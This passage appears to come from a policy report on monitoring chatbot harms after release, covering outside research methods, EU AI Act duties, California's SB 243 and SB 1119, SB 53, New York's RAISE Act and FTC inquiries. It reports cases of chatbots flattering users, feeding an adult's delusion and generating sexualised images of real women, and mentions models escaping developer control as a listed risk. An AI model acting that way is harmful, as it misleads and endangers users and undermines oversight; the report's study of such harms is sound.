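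Rowe and colleagues report that the effects of product changes were visible in the posts within days. However, they studied the posts afterwards, already knowing what OpenAI had done and when. They did not test how many false alarms the system would raise if a company used it to check for new problems weekly.

Some of the growth in posts probably reflects wider use of AI. The way the researchers chose their 1,000 Reddit communities would also exaggerate the growth. They selected communities by the share of posts about AI harm in May and June 2026, the last two months of the period, so they were less likely to include those that had worried about AI in early 2025 and then lost interest.

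Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, so Rowe and colleagues warn that their results probably underrepresent older people, women, people who do not speak English and marginalised groups. The study also left out comments and short posts and, like customer complaints, it misses people who do not know that a chatbot misled them. Allan Brooks, for example, could have posted about his mathematical discovery for three weeks without describing any harm.

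### What companies would need to share

Outsiders can study several companies at once and publish what they find without a company's permission. They can also hear from people who never used the product and so would not appear as users in a company's logs, such as the women in Grok's images. But each method misses information that only the company can provide.

| Outside method | What outsiders can see | What the company could add |
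|---|---|---|
| Counting public images | What the product posts | Private images, refused requests and complaints |
| Test accounts | How the product treats invented users | How often the same thing happens to real users |
| Incident databases | Cases that reach the news or a court | Total use and similar cases that nobody reported |
| Social media posts | What some users and bystanders choose to describe | Whether the logs confirm it and how many people it affected |

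The most useful addition would be totals alongside the counts of harm. Suppose OpenAI announced it had sent 300 parental alerts about suicide in one week. If a million teenagers had linked accounts and 0.15% of them showed signs of suicidal planning, it should have sent about 1,500. To judge the system, outsiders would need the number of linked accounts, the number of serious cases OpenAI found, the number of alerts it sent and how long they took. Figures by age group and month would also help show whether a product change had made a difference.

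These figures would still depend on the company's own classifiers, so the company would have to publish its definitions and error rates, including how many cases human reviewers found in a random sample of unflagged conversations. It would also need to date any changes to the model, the product and the classifier, so that outsiders know which figures they can compare.

The Youth AI Safety Institute wants companies, including OpenAI, to give independent researchers access to products before and after release, data for building better tests, and the results of internal safety assessments. It also asks OpenAI to publish what triggers a parental alert and how quickly one should arrive. Random samples of real conversations would allow a stricter check, but users would have to agree to let outsiders read them, and those who agreed might not be typical.

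Some checks do not require private conversations. The Institute could send OpenAI the transcripts of its test conversations, and OpenAI could run them through the software that decides when to alert a parent. If the software flagged them, the alerts probably failed because the account links were too new, as OpenAI says. If it did not flag them, waiting three hours would not have produced an alert.

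## Laws that require monitoring after release

Outsiders often lack the figures to show how common a harm is, but a law can require companies to collect those figures or hand them over. By December 2026, the European Union, California and New York had passed laws that require some monitoring or reporting after release. Most of these laws cover only a limited set of products or very large disasters, so a chatbot that flatters or misleads adults can fall outside nearly all of them.

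### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The most detailed monitoring duties in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, apply to "high-risk" systems. Under Article 72, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market under its own name) must write a monitoring plan, then actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. Deployers must also watch how the system works and warn the provider about risks.

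Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The provider must notify the national authority once it finds that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. It generally has 15 days from learning of the incident, or 10 if someone died. It must then investigate the incident and correct the fault.

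In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, moves the deadline for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, from 2 August 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026) to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have to pass safety checks, such as medical devices, the new deadline is 2 August 2028. A system on the market before its deadline is generally exempt from the rules until its design changes significantly.

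The amendment also drops a planned compulsory template for monitoring plans. The European Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first deadline. This lets companies adapt their plans to their own organisation, but it will make the plans harder to compare.

It is unclear whether the monitoring duties have been delayed. The postponement covers only Chapter III of the Act, while Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* therefore lists both articles as applying since 2 August 2026 to AI in regulated products. But the article that defines a high-risk system is in the postponed chapter, so it is hard to say which systems the duties could cover before that chapter applies.

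Most customer chatbots will not be high-risk even after the deadlines, because the Act classifies systems mainly by their purpose. A bank's chatbot is on the Act's high-risk list if it assesses whether a customer can repay a loan, but not if it only explains how to apply for one. The fact that hundreds of millions of people confide in ChatGPT does not by itself put it on the list. The July amendment also makes clear that AI in a regulated product is not a safety component if it only assists users or adds convenience.

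### The largest general-purpose models

The Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations carries such risk. Since August 2025, these developers have had to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The July amendment did not postpone these duties.

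A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. Developers that sign it agree to gather information after release about four main risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. They also agree to report a death within 10 days and serious harm to physical or mental health within 15 days, from when they know or reasonably suspect that the model was involved. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

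These incident rules could cover a single suicide, which makes them broader than the American laws on the same models. But the deadline starts only when the developer suspects a link between its model and the harm. A company that never looks for distressed users will mostly learn of such cases from lawsuits and the news.

For chatbots that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, the July amendment lets the AI Office demand access to the system, inspect premises and order the company to keep data. If a company refuses to cooperate, the Office can impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or worldwide turnover for each day of delay.

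### California's companion chatbot laws

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) comes closest to requiring a company to monitor ordinary conversations. Most of its duties took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. It applies to "companion chatbots", which give human-like answers, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots used only for customer service, such as an airline's help desk bot. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* says companies may be unsure whether the law covers more general-purpose chatbots.

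An operator, meaning anyone who offers such a chatbot to people in California, must have a protocol to prevent it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish its details. A chatbot has to recognise suicidal users in order to refer them, so lawyers at ZwillGen suggest that operators may need real-time monitoring, although the law does not explicitly require anyone to scan conversations.

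From 1 July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. The report gives the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and describes the operator's protocols. The number of referrals alone doesn't show how well a company detects users at risk. A company that reports 60,000 referrals may have missed most of the 200,000 users who expressed suicidal thoughts, or only 10,000 users may have expressed them and most of the referrals were repeats or false alarms. The law limits the report to the listed information, so a company would have to publish the number of users, missed cases and false alarms separately.

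Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. They can also ask a court to order the company to change its practices. This gives companies a reason to comply even if no official reads their protocols. But a user who never received a referral may not know that the law required one.

In September 2026 California added a children's safety law, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. OpenAI supported it. The law replaces SB 243's rules for minors but keeps the annual report and the right to sue. Its main duties start on 1 July 2027, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

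Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator will have to assess its risks to children and reduce them. Chatbots open to children must have reasonable safeguards to keep them from flattering users excessively, encouraging emotional reliance or discouraging breaks. The default limits on children's chats will be an hour at a time and two hours a day. Operators must also let outsiders report incidents to them, and the state's attorney general must open a complaint channel by 2028.

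Under a California law, a chatbot operator that decides a child is in "credible and imminent" danger must either notify a linked parent or give the child an easy way to contact a crisis line. The operator must tell a parent, where practicable, only if it knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports a stronger requirement, that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

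The trigger resembles the threshold OpenAI used for police referrals in the Tumbler Ridge case, and could likewise miss a danger that builds over months. The duty also depends on what the operator has determined, so a company that examines conversations less closely will have to act less often.

An earlier version of SB 1119 would have produced more evidence about real use. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes a draft in which risk assessments had to consider "empirical data from actual use". The draft would also have given qualified researchers access to anonymised audit data and required the attorney general to publish an annual report. None of these provisions is in the final law. An operator can therefore complete its risk assessment with tests alone, even though OpenAI has found differences between test results and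 live behaviour in its own products.

### Laws about much larger harms

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, cover the most powerful AI models. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks, and all developers of these models must report critical safety incidents. California gives them 15 days to report an incident. New York will allow 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article by The Paypers.

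SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also happen in one of the ways the law lists, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The law also counts some smaller events as incidents, including a loss of control that injures someone. But it does not list encouraging a user's delusion, even if a chatbot does this to many users one at a time.

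Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue that high thresholds like these cause official systems to undercount harm. The criticism is fair if the aim is to measure harm to customers, but SB 53 is meant to warn of disasters. Lowering its threshold to include every bad conversation would make those warnings hard to find among the other reports, so a separate system for consumer harm would work better.

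### The FTC's questions to seven companies

A government can also ask companies what monitoring they already do. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they measure, test and monitor their chatbots' negative effects on children and teenagers, before and after release. It also asked how they make money from users' engagement and enforce their age limits.

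The FTC used its power under section 6(b) of the FTC Act to study an industry without accusing any company of breaking the law. The seven companies that received orders had to answer, but they did not have to start monitoring anything new. A company that had never measured emotional dependence among teenagers could answer that it had not.

The answers would allow a direct comparison of monitoring at seven companies, but such studies can take years to reach the public. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its findings in September 2024. Companies may replace their chatbots' models many times in that time.

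### How the laws would apply to four cases

The table shows what each law would probably have required if it had been fully in force at the time and had covered the users involved. "Look" means monitor or assess the risk, "report" means tell an authority, and "act" means protect users or correct the product.

| Law | April 2025 update | Users in crisis | Tumbler Ridge | Grok images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
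| EU high-risk rules | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| EU rules for the largest models | Look, if flattery counts as large-scale manipulation | Report deaths or serious harm linked to the model | Perhaps report after the attack | Perhaps report a breach of fundamental rights |
| EU ban on "nudification" | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Act to prevent and correct the most explicit images |
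| California's SB 243 | Nothing | Look for suicidal users, act by referring them, report yearly totals | Nothing about violence to others | Nothing |
| California's SB 1119 | Look at risks to children and act to limit flattery of them | Act if a child is in imminent danger | Act to stop the chatbot encouraging a child to hurt others | Act, but only for child users |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

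SB 1119 would have most clearly affected the April 2025 update, because it would have required OpenAI to assess the risks to children before release. OpenAI might have argued that a change of personality was not a "substantial modification", which the law defines as one that materially changes how the chatbot functions or performs. No law in the table clearly required companies to test whether a chatbot flatters adults.

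These laws protect users in crisis the most, but mainly those who are suicidal or under 18. Neither California law would have done much to help Allan Brooks, an adult with a delusion about mathematics. Under the EU rules, OpenAI might have had to report his case as serious harm to mental health if someone at the company had linked what he described in his emails to the model.

None of these laws would have required OpenAI to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge account. SB 1119's crisis duties apply only to children who may harm themselves. The attack killed eight people and wounded 27, which is below SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties.

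The ban on nudification would have required the most direct action over Grok. It covers systems that lack adequate safeguards and that foreseeably and repeatedly produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. In its explanation of the ban, the European Union lists abuse detection as a possible safeguard. It also expects providers to correct misuse that they observe or that others report, so xAI could hardly have waited eleven days to respond.

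The part of the ban that protects adults covers only realistic images that show exposed intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. It expressly excludes partly nude images that show neither. Many of Grok's edits put women in bikinis, so a large share of the roughly three million sexualised images might have remained legal under this rule. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, already required X, as a very large platform, to assess and reduce risks to the public and submit to audits. Regulators will look at those assessments first when AI is built into such a platform.

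### Linking data on use and harm

All these laws leave the evidence in separate places. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) proposes solving this by having governments link three kinds of data. The first is which products and industries use each model, which the companies hosting the models know best. The second is how people use those products, which the product makers know. The third is the resulting harm, which may appear in complaints, surveys or hospital records.

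Suppose that 100 health apps receive 20 complaints about wrong medicine doses in a month, and no app receives more than one. Each company might reasonably dismiss its complaint as a one-off. Suppose also that 16 of the complaints came from the 20 apps that use a certain model. That is 0.8 complaints per app, compared with 0.05 for the other 80 apps. A faulty model could explain the difference, but so could heavier use. If those 20 apps handle 80% of all the conversations, they should receive about 16 of the 20 complaints even if their model is no worse than the others. An investigator therefore needs data on complaints, on which model each app uses, and on how many conversations each app handles to tell whether the model is faulty.

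Stein and colleagues suggest starting with a few figures, such as the number of users, use by industry and region, and the share of requests for purposes like therapy or screening job applicants. Officials would analyse these and revise their requests based on which were useful. Governments could ask companies to share the data voluntarily, as Britain's statistics office does with payment companies, but the most cooperative companies would supply most of the evidence. A legal duty would avoid that bias, though officials would have to know enough to ask for the right figures.

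Another limit of the proposal is that the linked data would be less complete for models that users run privately than for services such as ChatGPT. When a developer lets anyone download a model, people can run it on their own computers, where no company sees what they do with it.

### The comparison with medicines

Stein and colleagues point to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which combines doctors' observations of individual patients with data on a drug's effects across the population. It can then add a warning to the label or, in extreme cases, take the drug off the market. Williams and Scurrell also consider drug monitoring the closest parallel for AI harms that develop slowly, because trials before approval miss effects that appear only over time or in certain groups.

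The comparison with drugs supports monitoring chatbots after release, but chatbots differ from drugs in at least three ways. People use them privately, no doctor prescribes them or follows up about side effects, and they change constantly. A pill stays the same from month to month, but the flattering version of ChatGPT was in use for only a few days, so a report that mentions only "ChatGPT" may not identify the version that caused the harm.

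The hardest problem is determining which harms a chatbot caused, because most harms linked to chatbots are also common without them. Suppose a million teenagers use a chatbot, and 20,000 of them would need treatment for a mental health crisis in a year even without it. A 1% increase caused by the chatbot would mean 200 extra crises, but this would be hard to see because chance alone typically moves the total up or down by about 140. A faulty version with the same effect, used for just one week, would add about four crises to an expected 385, too few to notice.

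Now suppose a drug causes 200 cases of a rare liver disease in a million patients, and only ten would have had the disease without the drug. The harm is the same size, but doctors would see 21 times as many cases as usual. Counting reports works well for rare, distinctive side effects and badly for small increases in common problems.

AI companies have an advantage over drug makers because they can keep a record of every conversation. They can also run A/B tests, which are much fairer than comparing users with non-users. The records would still have to be linked to what happened to people afterwards, and the privacy problem is most serious at that step.

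Experience in other industries also suggests that collecting reports is not enough. Stein and colleagues note that incident reporting in healthcare works best when it leads to standard corrective action. Accident investigations have sharply reduced transport deaths, but only in high-income countries. Even medical AI is poorly monitored. Williams and Scurrell cite a finding that only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools have a plan for surveillance after release.

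### Cost, privacy and paper compliance

Businesses object that monitoring laws cost too much. During the debate on SB 1119, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill's requirements too prescriptive and burdensome, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The industry group TechNet complained that the bill overlapped with SB 243, and the American Innovators Network said the costs would fall disproportionately on start-ups.

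The final law addresses some of these objections. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue do not need audits until 2032, and a company can reuse an assessment or audit done under a similar law. However, a small companion app may have fewer safeguards than ChatGPT and more emotionally dependent users, and the exemption means that nobody outside the company will have to audit it for years. Basing the audit requirement on the number of children who use a product, instead of on revenue, would reduce this problem.

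Privacy is a harder objection to answer, because companies cannot detect a suicidal user without analysing private messages. Stein and Dunlop warn that government scanning of people's chats would limit political freedom, especially as politics becomes more authoritarian. They mention less intrusive options, such as samples that companies share voluntarily or rules that apply only to autonomous AI agents and high-risk industries. The second option would protect users' privacy but exclude most of the conversations in which customers have come to harm.

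SB 243's annual reports give totals and cannot include personal information, so they reveal much less than transcripts would. SB 1119, by contrast, requires an operator to keep the relevant conversations for at least three years after a parental alert, or once it knows of a death or serious self-harm. The operator cannot delete the child's account in that time. Families will find it easier to learn what happened, which was a central problem in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, but a teenager who recovers will be unable to have the conversations erased during that period.

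A third objection is that companies will produce documents instead of protecting people. SB 1119's auditors will report whether an operator has set up suitable policies and followed them. A company could pass with a well-documented crisis protocol that misses half the children in danger. The operator also chooses and pays the auditor, and the public sees only a high-level summary of the confidential report. Stein and colleagues warn that industry-funded monitoring can be poor without the right incentives.

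The law contains some protection against this. The lead auditor must certify the results under penalty of perjury, payment cannot depend on the findings, and the report must include the tests the operator used to check whether its safeguards work. The attorney general can obtain the full report for cause. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, so a negligent failure that affected 10,000 children could cost up to $50 million. Courts can also compare a company's written policies with what it did.

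Regulators could make it harder for companies to comply only on paper by asking for measured results. To test a crisis protocol, an auditor could send the chatbot 500 realistic conversations, half of them involving danger, and publish how many of the dangerous ones it detected and how many false alarms it raised. The auditor could then read a random sample of real conversations, under strict confidentiality, to check whether the test conversations resembled them. Neither California law requires such an audit or prevents an operator from agreeing to one.
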